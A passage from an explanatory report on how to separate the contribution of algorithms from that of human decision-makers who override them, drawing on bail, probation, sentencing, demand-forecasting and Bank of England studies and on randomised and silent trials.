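To find out why the groups differed, the researchers trained a model for each group to predict its decisions from the facts the algorithm used. If judges had followed these models, the two groups would have had almost the same misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have, which is U in the notation for human decisions.

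Some of that information was in the report each judge received. Weaker judges were more reluctant than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, though this did predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

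Better prediction may not fully explain the stronger judges' results. These judges were also 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If those conditions prevented misconduct, part of what the method measures as skill in choosing safer people would be the effect of the conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges' own decisions, and it would have reduced crime more than the judges did. A likely reason is that the model reproduced the judges' general habits but not their inconsistencies.

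In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the decisions such models fail to predict. They studied 22,361 bail cases handled by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they found all the small decision trees (short sequences of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and pending cases) that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. They called a case unexplainable if all of these trees predicted the magistrate's decision incorrectly.

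Between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases could not be explained from the database alone. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these cases and found an explanation for each one. Some had data errors, some involved charges outside the county that the database didn't include, and in others the magistrate had mentioned a detail that no field recorded. An evaluator with only the database might have dismissed all of these decisions as arbitrary.

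With the unexplainable cases set aside, simple rules captured at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. But magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would also do well overall. A magistrate treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, compared with only about 55% for two different magistrates. The study did not test whose decisions led to less misconduct, so it can't show which magistrates were right.

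### Overrides in probation and prison services

Probation and prison services often store both the original risk level and the level an officer chose, and call the change a professional override. *Betting Against the Odds* traces the idea to a 1990 proposal by Andrews and colleagues, who wanted a middle course between following a score strictly and relying on unstructured judgement. For people supervised in the community, researchers can observe rearrests whichever level the officer chose, so they avoid the worst of the selective-labels problem.

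*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) analyses 58,524 assessments by American federal probation officers. The assessment tool puts people into four risk levels, and a supervisor must approve any override. Officers overrode the tool's level in 9.4% of assessments, and 98% of those overrides raised it. The table compares people whom officers moved to the highest level with people whose level they did not change.

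| Original level | Rearrested within a year, level unchanged | Rearrested within a year, moved to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

The people whom officers moved up had rearrest rates that matched those of people at their original level. If the officers had spotted dangers that the tool missed, the rates for the people they moved up should have been closer to 32%.

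The override also changed how officers treated people. Low-risk people moved to the highest level had 3.1 contacts a month with their officer or the officer's sources, compared with 1.1 for those left at low risk. More than half of all low-risk people with an override received treatment services paid for by the probation office, compared with a tenth of those without one. Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, but this would explain the table only if it almost exactly cancelled out the hidden extra risk at all three levels, which seems unlikely.

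Many officers had reasons for overriding the tool other than correcting its prediction. About half of the overrides involved people classified as sex offenders, whom federal policy places at the highest level while an officer assesses them. Officers must justify discretionary overrides in writing, and Cohen and colleagues sorted these justifications by computer. In 35% of cases the officer cited drug or alcohol problems, which the tool already counts. In 13% the officer cited location monitoring, which takes a lot of staff time, and the researchers suspect that some officers raised the risk level because of their workload. The justifications also showed that 45% of the overrides filed as discretionary were actually made for policy reasons.

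Other studies have found that professional overrides make risk levels less accurate. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers had overridden 15.4% of the levels, again nearly always upwards, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the originals. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* (McCafferty, 2017) found the same for young people in Ohio, although the adjusted levels still had some predictive value.

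These studies are much less informative about officers who think a score is too high. Federal officers lowered the level of only 6 of the 3,356 people the tool rated high-risk. They moved 20 people from moderate to low/moderate, and two of those were rearrested, which is about the usual rate for the lower level. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues were far more willing to be lenient, and nearly half of their overrides released someone the algorithm would have detained.

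### Mercy, youth and the Virginia tool

Accuracy is a reasonable standard for a bail judge whose only lawful concern is misconduct before trial. It is less suitable for sentencing, where a judge may have other goals, such as sparing a young offender from prison.

Stevenson and Doleac found signs of this in Virginia. The recommendations influenced sentences, since defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for alternative punishment were 6 percentage points less likely to be jailed than those who narrowly missed the cutoff. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* likewise found that lenient recommendations led to more lenient bail decisions in marginal cases. But Virginia's judges diverted only 44% of the defendants recommended for alternative punishment, and they also diverted 16% of those without a recommendation.

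Stevenson and Doleac built an alternative risk score from a wider set of records and found no relationship between it and judges' departures from the tool. There should have been one if judges departed because they could judge risk better, so the result makes other motives more plausible. It doesn't rule out useful private information, because the score could not include what a judge noticed in court.

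Judges were most clearly lenient towards young defendants. Those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports similar comparisons of sentence length that also adjust for the judge and the alternative risk score. Young defendants' sentences were about 23% shorter. Women's sentences were about an eighth shorter than men's, and married and unemployed defendants also received somewhat shorter sentences. Black defendants' sentences were about an eighth longer.

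Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the risk score. But courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who doesn't know how much age contributes to a score may unintentionally punish a defendant for being young. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were very familiar with the tool, while 22% were slightly familiar or unfamiliar with it.

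Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, defendants with low scores avoided jail, and everyone else received the sentence that judges typically gave for the same score and guideline recommendation, regardless of age. Few young defendants scored low enough to avoid jail, and the rest lost the leniency judges had been showing them. Relative to older defendants, under-23s' chance of being jailed rose by 15 percentage points and their sentences grew by 53%. When judges had used the tool at their discretion, those relative increases were 4 percentage points and 12%.

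Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in the published version of their paper that full adherence would also have reduced incarceration overall. The size of that benefit depends on what counts as following the tool, because a low-risk defendant who would otherwise go to prison could receive either probation or a shorter jail term. In the appendix's four simulations, average sentences fell by between about 12% and 51%. The chance of being jailed fell in three of them, by up to 19 percentage points, and rose by 5 points in the fourth. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the simulations implied slightly more reoffending.

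Introducing the tool led to no overall fall in jailing and no robust fall in reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to judges' leniency towards young defendants. They also argue that earlier researchers, including Kleinberg and colleagues, may have mistaken some deliberate leniency for bad prediction. The tool was also not very accurate, with an AUC of 0.58. Even Stevenson and Doleac's own model, which used many more inputs, reached only 0.59.

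Not every departure from the tool can be justified as mercy. Judges' discretion shortened young people's sentences, but it was also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants at the same score, and Stevenson and Doleac found no difference in measured risk that explained this. Judges may also follow the tool for reasons unrelated to risk. Several told the researchers that a low score offered some protection from public anger if a person they had released reoffended. A judge who ignored a tick and imposed the usual jail term may have doubted the score, thought the crime deserved jail or approved a plea bargain, and did not have to record the reason.

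## Adjusted and pooled forecasts: telling the model's skill from the forecaster's

Forecasts are usually easier to judge than bail decisions, because people can observe the outcome whichever forecast they used. A company that has kept both the system forecast and the final one can score each against actual sales, unless the forecast itself affected sales.

Suppose a model predicts sales of 600, a planner cuts this to 550, and the shop stocks 550. Customers want 620, so the shop sells out. Compared with sales, the planner's forecast looks exactly right and the model's looks 50 too high, but compared with demand, the model's was 20 too low and the planner's 70 too low. Central banks have a similar problem, because a forecast of high inflation can prompt them to raise interest rates, which brings inflation down. *Beyond the Numbers*, by Kourentzes and Fildes, adds that central banks may also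 use a published forecast to send a deliberate signal about policy.

### Scoring the model and the planner separately

If an error is the outcome minus the forecast, then

final error = system error − adjustment

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives an example in which a system forecasts sales of 600, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and the company sells 580. The system's forecast was already too high, with an error of −20, and the planner's adjustment of +50 increased the error to −70. An evaluator who knows the adjustment can add it to the final error to recover the system's error of −20.

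*Forecast value added* is the accuracy that people gain or lose by changing a statistical forecast (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025, *Forecast value added in demand planning*). For a single forecast, it is the absolute error of the system's forecast minus the absolute error of the final forecast. Here it is 20 − 70 = −50, so the planner's change increased the error by 50 units. Some studies subtract the other way round, so a negative number means an improvement.

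The planner's change from 600 to 650 would have helped if sales had been above 625, the midpoint. In general, an adjustment helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it needed to be. A planner who correctly expects higher sales than the model does can still make the forecast worse. If the shop had sold 620, the model would have been off by 20 and the planner by 30.

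Summary figures about adjustments are not enough to work out the model's accuracy. Suppose a planner raised one forecast by 50 and cut another by 50, and the final errors (actual minus forecast) were +10 and −10, but nobody knows which error belongs to which product. If the raised forecast had the +10 error, the model's errors were +60 and −60. If it had the −10 error, they were +40 and −40. The model's average error is zero in both cases, so an evaluator can tell that it was unbiased but not how far off it was. To measure that, the company needs both the model's forecast and the adjusted forecast for each product.

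Several people may change the same forecast in turn. Doherty (2024) describes forecast value added as a way to evaluate each of these changes. Suppose the model forecasts sales of 600 units, a planner raises this to 650, a sales director raises it to 700, and the company sells 640. The errors are 40, 10 and 60 units, so the planner reduced the error by 30 units and the director increased it by 50. A company that had stored only the first and last forecasts would find that the error grew by 20 units and might wrongly stop the planner from making changes.

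### Adjustments at four companies

Fildes and Goodwin studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a food company, a pharmaceutical firm, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. They report that people adjusted 75% of the statistical forecasts on average. This can't be a share of all the forecasts, because *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the four companies, reports that only 19% of 66,068 forecasts were adjusted. Forecasters adjusted 61% to 92% of forecasts at the three manufacturers but only 8% to 14% at the retailer, which supplied most of the data. The retailer had four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, so they probably had no time to adjust most of them.

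The working paper kept both forecasts for every product, so the model and the forecasters can be scored separately. The table gives the results for the manufacturers. Each error is a percentage of actual sales, and the means exclude some extreme values.

| What forecasters did | Number of forecasts | Mean error, system forecast | Mean error, final forecast | Median error, system forecast | Median error, final forecast |
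|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left it alone | 3,174 | 60.5% | 60.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Raised it | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Lowered it | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Lowering forecasts clearly helped. Raising them reduced the median error slightly but increased the mean error by more than ten points, because some of the increases were much too large. The forecasters tended to raise the right forecasts, as sales in those cases typically came in about 10% above the model's forecast. But they raised them too far, and sales typically came in about 9% below the final forecast.

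About a third of the increases (34.4%) were in the wrong direction, as were 28.3% of the cuts. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the wrong-direction increases to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They found no evidence that forecasters had merely expected the effects of promotions too early. In the working paper, 43.3% of increases that followed a wrong-direction adjustment were also in the wrong direction, which would be surprising if the extra sales were just arriving a month late. Shortages might also make cuts look better than they were, because the researchers compared forecasts with sales rather than demand, as in the example of the shop that stocked 550 units.

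Fildes and Goodwin estimate that adjustments reduced the manufacturers' mean error by 3.6 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments. These figures don't seem comparable. The table reproduces the 3.6 points as an average over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, whereas the 20-point fall occurred among the 3,392 that forecasters lowered. Averaged over all 7,405, the reduction under a ban would have been about nine points, which is still large but less than half of what the article suggests.

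Larger adjustments did better than small ones. At the manufacturers, 74% of above-average increases were in the right direction, compared with 55% of smaller ones. For cuts, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have good information, because doing so takes courage. This is plausible, but the working paper could not test the explanation separately because it used the size of an adjustment to measure how reliable the information was. The small changes also took time. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of staff time.

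The forecasts that people left alone are not a fair sample, just as patients whom hospital staff chose not to treat are not. An evaluator without the original forecasts might still judge the model only on these. The manufacturers' models would then look better than they were by the median error, but worse by the mean. Their median error was 13.6% on the untouched forecasts and about 20% on the ones people changed.

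Even a stored system forecast may reflect poor human choices. Some of the companies fitted their statistical methods to only the last six months of sales, which is often too little to reveal a pattern. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales gave a lower mean error than either the system forecast or the final forecast. An adjustment can therefore add value just by making up for a badly set-up model. Forecast value added compares the person with the model the company used, which may not be the best one it could have used.

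A record of the reasons for each adjustment would help separate useful information from guesswork. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. This suggests that an evaluator should check the records before relying on them, though it doesn't show that the respondents were exaggerating, because the survey and the observations covered different companies.

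A more recent analysis by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets covers a wider range of companies, using a common framework to analyse about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. They found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products, with differences between datasets. That share doesn't show whether the gains were larger than the losses. In a talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) reported that cuts again worked better than increases, and that forecasters made poor use of relevant information and seemed to respond to irrelevant factors.

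### A forecast that was really a stock target

The retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops should hold rather than how much they would sell. If the model predicted sales of 500, a forecaster might enter 550 so that the shops would run out only if demand was unusually high. This explains why their increases did badly as sales forecasts: they more than doubled the mean error, from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were either too large or in the wrong direction.

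This is an example of the omitted-payoff problem, since the evaluators scored accuracy but the forecasters also cared about empty shelves. Asking people about their goals may not reveal this. In the working paper, every forecaster interviewed had agreed that accurate forecasts were an objective, but they could also have had other objectives.

A stock target needs a different test. If a shop wants to run out in only 5% of weeks, demand should exceed the target in about 5% of weeks, and sales will normally be well below it. The retailer had never decided how often it was willing to run out, so nobody could apply this test either. Because the forecasters were also adjusting for promotions, nobody could tell from the final number how much of an increase was a prediction and how much was spare stock.

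The label "forecast" could mislead other managers too. Companies use demand forecasts in later decisions about purchasing and allocation (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024). A buyer who mistook 550 for expected sales might add a safety margin that the number already contained. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that forecasters first give their best estimate of demand and then adjust it for the costs of having too much or too little stock. If the company stores both numbers along with the system forecast, it can judge the model, the sales prediction and the stock decision separately.

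### Economists who published their adjustments

Economic forecasters also change what their models produce, but these changes are harder to undo. A macroeconomic model is a set of equations for quantities such as consumer spending, wages and imports, which affect one another. A *residual adjustment* is an amount the forecaster adds to the result of one equation. For example, if the spending equation's results have been £1 billion too low in each of the last four quarters, the forecaster may add £1 billion to its next few results.

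Forecasters also use these adjustments for events that are difficult to put into an equation. Surrey and Ormerod (1977), in *Formal and Informal Aspects of Forecasting With an Econometric Model*, discuss the alternative of adding a variable that equals 1 when a government has an incomes policy (a policy of restraining pay) and 0 when it doesn't. Such a variable gives every incomes policy the same effect, but a forecaster who knows the details of a new policy can choose a more suitable adjustment.

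Surrey and Ormerod worked at Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research. They acknowledged that the institute, like other forecasters, had published papers about its model but little about how flexibly its staff used it. In 1977 the institute first published a table of its residual adjustments and announced that the table would appear regularly with its quarterly forecasts.

Readers of such a table could see what the forecasters had added, but not how much it changed the final forecast. An extra £1 billion of consumer spending, for example, may also raise imports, employment and wages elsewhere in the model. Finding the overall effect requires running the model again without the adjustment.

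A research bureau at the University of Warwick had the material to do this between 1983 and 1999. According to the university's *More about the ESRC Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau*, forecasting groups regularly deposited their models and databases there, and those funded by the bureau's sponsors had to do so under their research contracts. The Bank of England, one of the sponsors, deposited its own model only occasionally and voluntarily. *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, a survey of the field, describes the bureau as mainly interested in the models' validity and behaviour rather than the accuracy of the forecasts.

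Wallis and Whitley (1991), in *Sources of error in forecasts and expectations*, used this archive to separate the model's contribution from the forecaster's. They had the original forecasts that four independent groups published over four years in the 1980s, along with every assumption and adjustment. To see how reruns can divide up an error, suppose a group forecasts inflation of 3%, but inflation turns out to be 5%, partly because oil costs more than the group assumed.

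| Run of the model | Inflation |
|---|---|
| Published forecast, with the assumed oil price and the adjustments | 3.0% |
| Actual oil price, with the adjustments | 4.2% |
| Actual oil price, without the adjustments | 3.4% |
| What happened | 5.0% |

The published forecast was 2 points too low. The wrong oil price accounts for 1.2 points. With the right oil price and no adjustments, the model would have been 1.6 points too low, and the forecaster's adjustments reduced that by 0.8 points. Together these make up the error (1.2 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 2.0). The split can depend on the order of the steps, because an adjustment may have a different effect when the oil price is different.

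Wallis and Whitley found that forecasters' adjustments contributed substantially to the forecasts' performance. The published forecasts were usually better than model runs made afterwards without adjustments, even though those runs used the actual values of outside factors such as oil prices. An evaluator who mistook the published forecasts for the models' unadjusted output would therefore usually have overrated the models.

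Much of the forecasters' contribution came from adjustments that matched the model to the state of the economy at the start of the forecast period. These adjustments were useful, but some may not have required much economic insight, since a program could make a similar correction by carrying the last known error forward. Predicting the effect of an unusual policy would be better evidence of a forecaster's skill, so recording the two kinds of adjustment separately would help.

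### The Bank of England's mechanical benchmark

The Bank of England's *Report on modelling and forecasting at the BoE*, an earlier review, describes forecasting at the Bank as a series of technical adjustments to the equations of its core model. The reviewer thought the system worked very well, but observed that when equations failed, staff had made small changes rather than exploring different approaches.

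*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) put more emphasis on this weakness. Bank staff started each quarterly forecast from the previous one and made marginal changes. Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, accepted that judgement would always be necessary but warned that repeated adjustments could hide faults in the models. A bad model could then stay in use because the adjusted forecasts were good.

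Bernanke's fifth recommendation was that staff identify significant forecast errors and their sources, regularly evaluate the models involved, and look closely at any variable whose forecast always depended on judgement from outside the models. Staff and policymakers should then discuss whether to change the models or the judgements. Bernanke also wanted a system that tracked judgements over time, so that staff could later work out how much of an error came from judgement, the models or assumptions about matters such as energy prices.

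The Bank published a new method for evaluating its forecasts in January 2026. In *Learning from forecast errors*, Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) compare the published forecasts with those from a "hands-free" version of COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model. They ran the model on the data available at the time of each past forecast, without the usual judgements of staff and policymakers. In one version they also gave it the outside assumptions behind the published forecast, such as energy prices and interest rates, while in the other the model predicted these itself.

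The table shows the model's root mean squared error in forecasting inflation from 2015 to 2025, divided by that of the published forecast. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large misses. A ratio above 1 means that the published forecast was more accurate.

| Quarters ahead | Model with the Bank's assumptions | Model without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 1.00 | 3.13 |
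| 1 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 1.05 |

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) notes that the inputs to the version of the model in the middle column included the staff's own near-term forecasts. This probably explains why the ratios for the first two quarters are exactly 1. The column therefore doesn't show that the model alone could match the Bank's forecasters from the first quarter onwards. Without the staff's forecasts, the model's typical error for the current quarter was three times as large. The staff closed that gap using survey data, specialised statistical models and their own judgement.

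Two and three years ahead, the model with the Bank's assumptions had errors 8% to 9% smaller than those of the published forecasts. This is weak evidence that judgement made the forecasts less accurate, because there were only 31 to 35 forecasts at these horizons and they covered overlapping periods that included a pandemic and an energy crisis. The Bank describes the results as broadly similar.

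The benchmark also had some benefit of hindsight. It used the version of COMPASS that the Bank adopted in 2025, whose treatment of energy draws on the experience of recent years. Abiry and colleagues re-estimated the model for each date using only the data available then, but its design still came after the energy crisis. The forecasters of 2021 had an older model, so the comparison can't show how much they improved on the model they had.

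The gap between the two forecasts reflects more than judgement, because the Bank also uses results from many other models in its published forecast. In 2023 and 2024, for example, policymakers assumed that high wage growth and inflation would last longer than their usual models implied, which helped to reduce the errors. They based this assumption partly on a separate model of wages and prices, so part of the improvement came from that model.

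Judgement seems to have helped with some variables and not with others, a difference that an average over all variables would hide. The Bank credits judgement with making short-term forecasts of economic growth much more accurate during the pandemic. For unemployment in the current quarter, a simple model based only on past unemployment had a typical error about a third the size of the published forecast's. The Bank attributes this partly to repeated changes in the end date of the government's job support scheme, which its forecasts had relied on.

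The Bank has also used COMPASS to examine why its August 2021 forecast underestimated inflation in late 2022 by 8.2 percentage points. When staff updated the forecast with actual energy prices, they could account for about 4 of those points. This separates the error caused by wrong energy assumptions from the rest, but it doesn't distinguish between faults in the model, poor judgement and other economic shocks in the remainder. Abiry and colleagues say that the Bank intends to record judgements more systematically, which would make it possible to evaluate them individually.

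Statisticians often revise estimates of economic growth, sometimes years later, so the Bank normally scores its forecasts against figures published three years after the first release. Measured against the first release, its errors in estimating current growth exceeded one percentage point only during the pandemic, but measured against the later figures, they also did so in several other periods, including after the 2008 financial crisis. Companies scoring sales forecasts rarely have this problem, but anyone evaluating economic forecasts has to score the model and the forecaster against the same release.

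### When the "model" in a pool is partly a person

People and models can also make separate forecasts, which somebody then pools, often by averaging them. Pooling works well when the forecasts' errors partly cancel, but it can mislead readers about who contributed what if one forecast already incorporates the other.

Suppose a person's forecast and a model's forecast are both right on average, and their errors are independent, each with a variance (average squared error) of 1. The error of their simple average then has a variance of 0.5. If the team running the model secretly averages in the person's forecast and submits the result under the label "model", the entry scores 0.5, when the model alone would have scored 1.

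An evaluator who doesn't know this looks for the best way to combine the person's forecast with the "model" entry. If the person gets a weight of w and the entry gets the rest, the combined error is

w × H + (1 − w) × (H + A)/2

Its variance is (1 + w²)/2, which is smallest when w is zero, so the best weights ignore the person's forecast. The person supplied half of the winning entry, but the evaluator credits all of it to the model.

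The size of the mistake depends on how much of the person's forecast is hidden in the entry.

| Person's hidden share of the "model" entry | Variance of the entry's error | Best weight for the person's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 50% |
| 25% | 0.625 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 75% | 0.625 | −100% |

The ideal pool is always half person and half model. If the person's hidden share of the entry is 25%, the evaluator has to add more of the person's forecast to reach that balance. If it is 75%, the entry contains too much of the person's forecast, and the best formula gives that forecast a negative weight to compensate. An evaluator could easily misread the negative weight as a sign that the person was worse than useless.

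A simpler check, removing one forecast from the pool to see whether the pool gets worse, is no better. If the evaluator averages the person's forecast equally with the half-and-half entry, the result is three quarters person and one quarter model, with a variance of 0.625. Removing the person's forecast lowers the variance to 0.5, so that forecast seems to make the pool worse. But if the organisation then dismisses the person, the team can no longer mix the person's forecast into its entry, and the variance rises to 1, that of the model alone.

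Collecting more outcomes may not expose the mistake. In a second hypothetical case, the model has an error variance of 0.5 without any human help, and the person copies its forecast and adds random changes with a variance of 0.5. The person's error again has a variance of 1, and the two sets of errors are related in the same way as before. If the errors are normally distributed, the scores from the two cases are statistically indistinguishable. Yet dismissing the person would double the average squared error in the first case and make no difference in the second. The evaluator needs the model's unedited forecast to tell the cases apart.

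The same difficulty can arise in forecasting tournaments that compare people with AI systems, and in epidemic forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many research teams. A team that edits its model's output before submitting it has entered a mixture of the model's forecast and its own judgement, even if the entry is labelled as the model's. The mistake can also favour people. If a contestant averages a private forecast with an AI's and submits the result as "human", the calculation is the same with the names reversed, and the AI appears to contribute nothing. Organisers could avoid this by collecting the unedited model forecast and the person's first judgement as well as the final entry.

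Published forecasts can also influence one another even when they are all labelled correctly. The Bank of England finds that its inflation and growth forecasts have been about as accurate as the average forecast of outside organisations. But outside forecasters can read the Bank's earlier projections, and Kourentzes and Fildes cite evidence that central banks' projections influence other forecasts. The outside average may therefore include some of the Bank's judgement, which makes the similar accuracy weaker evidence of how well outsiders would forecast without it.

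## Experiments that separate the system's contribution from the person's

Courts and hospitals can rarely score a recommendation as easily as a company scores a stored sales forecast, because their decisions change the outcome or prevent anyone from observing it. Researchers have five main ways to address this problem. They can hide the recommendation from everyone, hide it in some cases, study cases where it was wrong by accident, ask for the person's own answer before showing it, or occasionally have it followed automatically.

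### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases and stores its recommendations, but the people making decisions don't see them. An evaluator can then count how often their decisions match the recommendations, and can score the system wherever the outcome is known. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's new sepsis model this way.

In a silent trial, people's decisions still affect outcomes, even though the system can't influence those decisions. In the hypothetical ward described earlier, 60 of the 100 patients with an alarm would deteriorate without treatment. If nurses who can't see the alarms notice 15 of those 60 and save them, the alarm's precision will appear to be 45%. That figure helps a hospital decide whether to buy the system, because it counts the patients whom ordinary care misses, but it understates the patients' risk without treatment. Similarly, a silent trial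 of a bail tool can't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Silent trials are cheaper and safer than the other designs. Their main drawback is delay, since patients go without advice that may turn out to be good. They also can't show how people will respond to the advice, so a system that did well in a silent trial may still achieve nothing once it is switched on.

### Showing the recommendation in half of the cases

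Researchers can measure how people respond to a recommendation by showing it in some cases and withholding it in others at random. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment. Court employees calculated the scores in every case. They gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the arrestee's criminal history if the case number ended in an even digit, and nothing from the tool if it ended in an odd digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which was next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group.

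The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return to court (a "signature bond"). The published results cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

The group without printouts works like a silent trial. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 659 of 943 cases (69.9%) when the recommendation was hidden and in 716 of 948 (75.5%) when the judge could see it. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so the judge would probably have made most of the matching decisions anyway. An evaluator with only the second figure might wrongly think that the tool was guiding three quarters of the judge's decisions.

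### Why the missing outcomes cancel out

A judge deciding on bail can make two kinds of mistake. One is to give a signature bond to somebody who then commits a crime, which later records reveal. The other is to demand cash bail from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can count mistakes of the second kind because of selective labels.

The trial can still show whether the recommendations made such mistakes more or less common. Call defendants "harmless" if they would commit no new crime on a signature bond. The judge gives each of them either a signature bond or cash bail, so in each group

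needless cash bail = all harmless defendants − harmless defendants given a signature bond

Nobody knows the number of harmless defendants. But chance decided who went into which group, so their share should be the same in both, apart from random variation. When the evaluator subtracts one group from the other, that unknown share cancels:

change in needless cash bail = −(change in harmless defendants given a signature bond)

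Court records contain everything on the right-hand side. The table applies this to the counts of new crimes in Imai and colleagues.

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

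With the recommendation shown, harmful releases were 1.1 percentage points less common. Harmless releases were 0.7 points more common, so needless cash bail must have been 0.7 points less common. Adding the two gives a fall of about 1.7 points in the judge's total errors. (An evaluator who thinks one mistake is worse than the other can weight them before adding.)

This simple estimate has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed the method, used slightly updated data, adjusted for arrestees' characteristics, and also found no significant change in errors.

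The method estimates the difference in error rates between the groups but not the error rate in either. In the group without the recommendation, anywhere from none to all of the 238 cash bail decisions could have been needless, so the judge's total error rate could have been between 22% and 48%.

The result is also weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because the judge rarely acted on it. If seeing a recommendation never pushed the judge towards the opposite decision, recommendations changed about one decision in eighteen, so even perfect advice could have reduced errors by no more than 5.6 percentage points. Like the stethoscope trial, this one randomised the offer of help, not whether people took it.

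### The tool on its own

The tool never set anyone's bail by itself in Dane County, so it is harder to establish how well it would perform alone. In the group without printouts, the judge and the tool disagreed in 284 cases. In 195, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the arrestee's later behaviour shows which was right. In the other 89, the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, so nobody knows which was right. As in D'Amour's lending example, each unknown case counts twice, so the difference between the tool's and the judge's error rates is uncertain by about 19 percentage points (twice 9.4%).

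Randomisation narrows this range. There were only 70 such cases when the judge could see the recommendations. Since the two groups should contain similar people, Ben-Michael and colleagues can use that group, which has fewer unknowns, to evaluate the tool, even when they compare it with the unaided judge. This reduces the uncertainty to about 15 points or less.

The range was narrow enough to show that the tool was harsher than the judge. It would have led to significantly more needless cash bail, but its rate of harmful releases was generally not significantly different from the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool's total error rate was significantly higher for missed court dates and violent crime.

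Whether the judge did better overall depends on how one weighs the mistakes. Looking at new crimes, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judge was preferable only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a crime. Many people would consider the release worse, and for them the trial is inconclusive. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

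Researchers can use the same data to test systems that had no part in the trial, as long as they can calculate what those systems would have recommended. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 the tool's inputs and asked for a decision in each case. Llama 3 would also have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. Because it is far weaker than current models and had no access to the police affidavit that the judge read, the test is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence of what AI can do.

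The best rule they found was to show the judge a recommendation only to flag people who had relatively high scores for both missed court dates and new crimes, plus a warning for violence. Even this rule would have reduced errors by only about one percentage point.

### When people change during the trial

These calculations assume that a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in the next. But people learn from advice, come to rely on it or grow tired of it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate four effects:

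- The *global effect* compares people who always have the system with people who never do.
- The *immediate effect* compares people using it for the first time with people who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares long-term users with first-time users.
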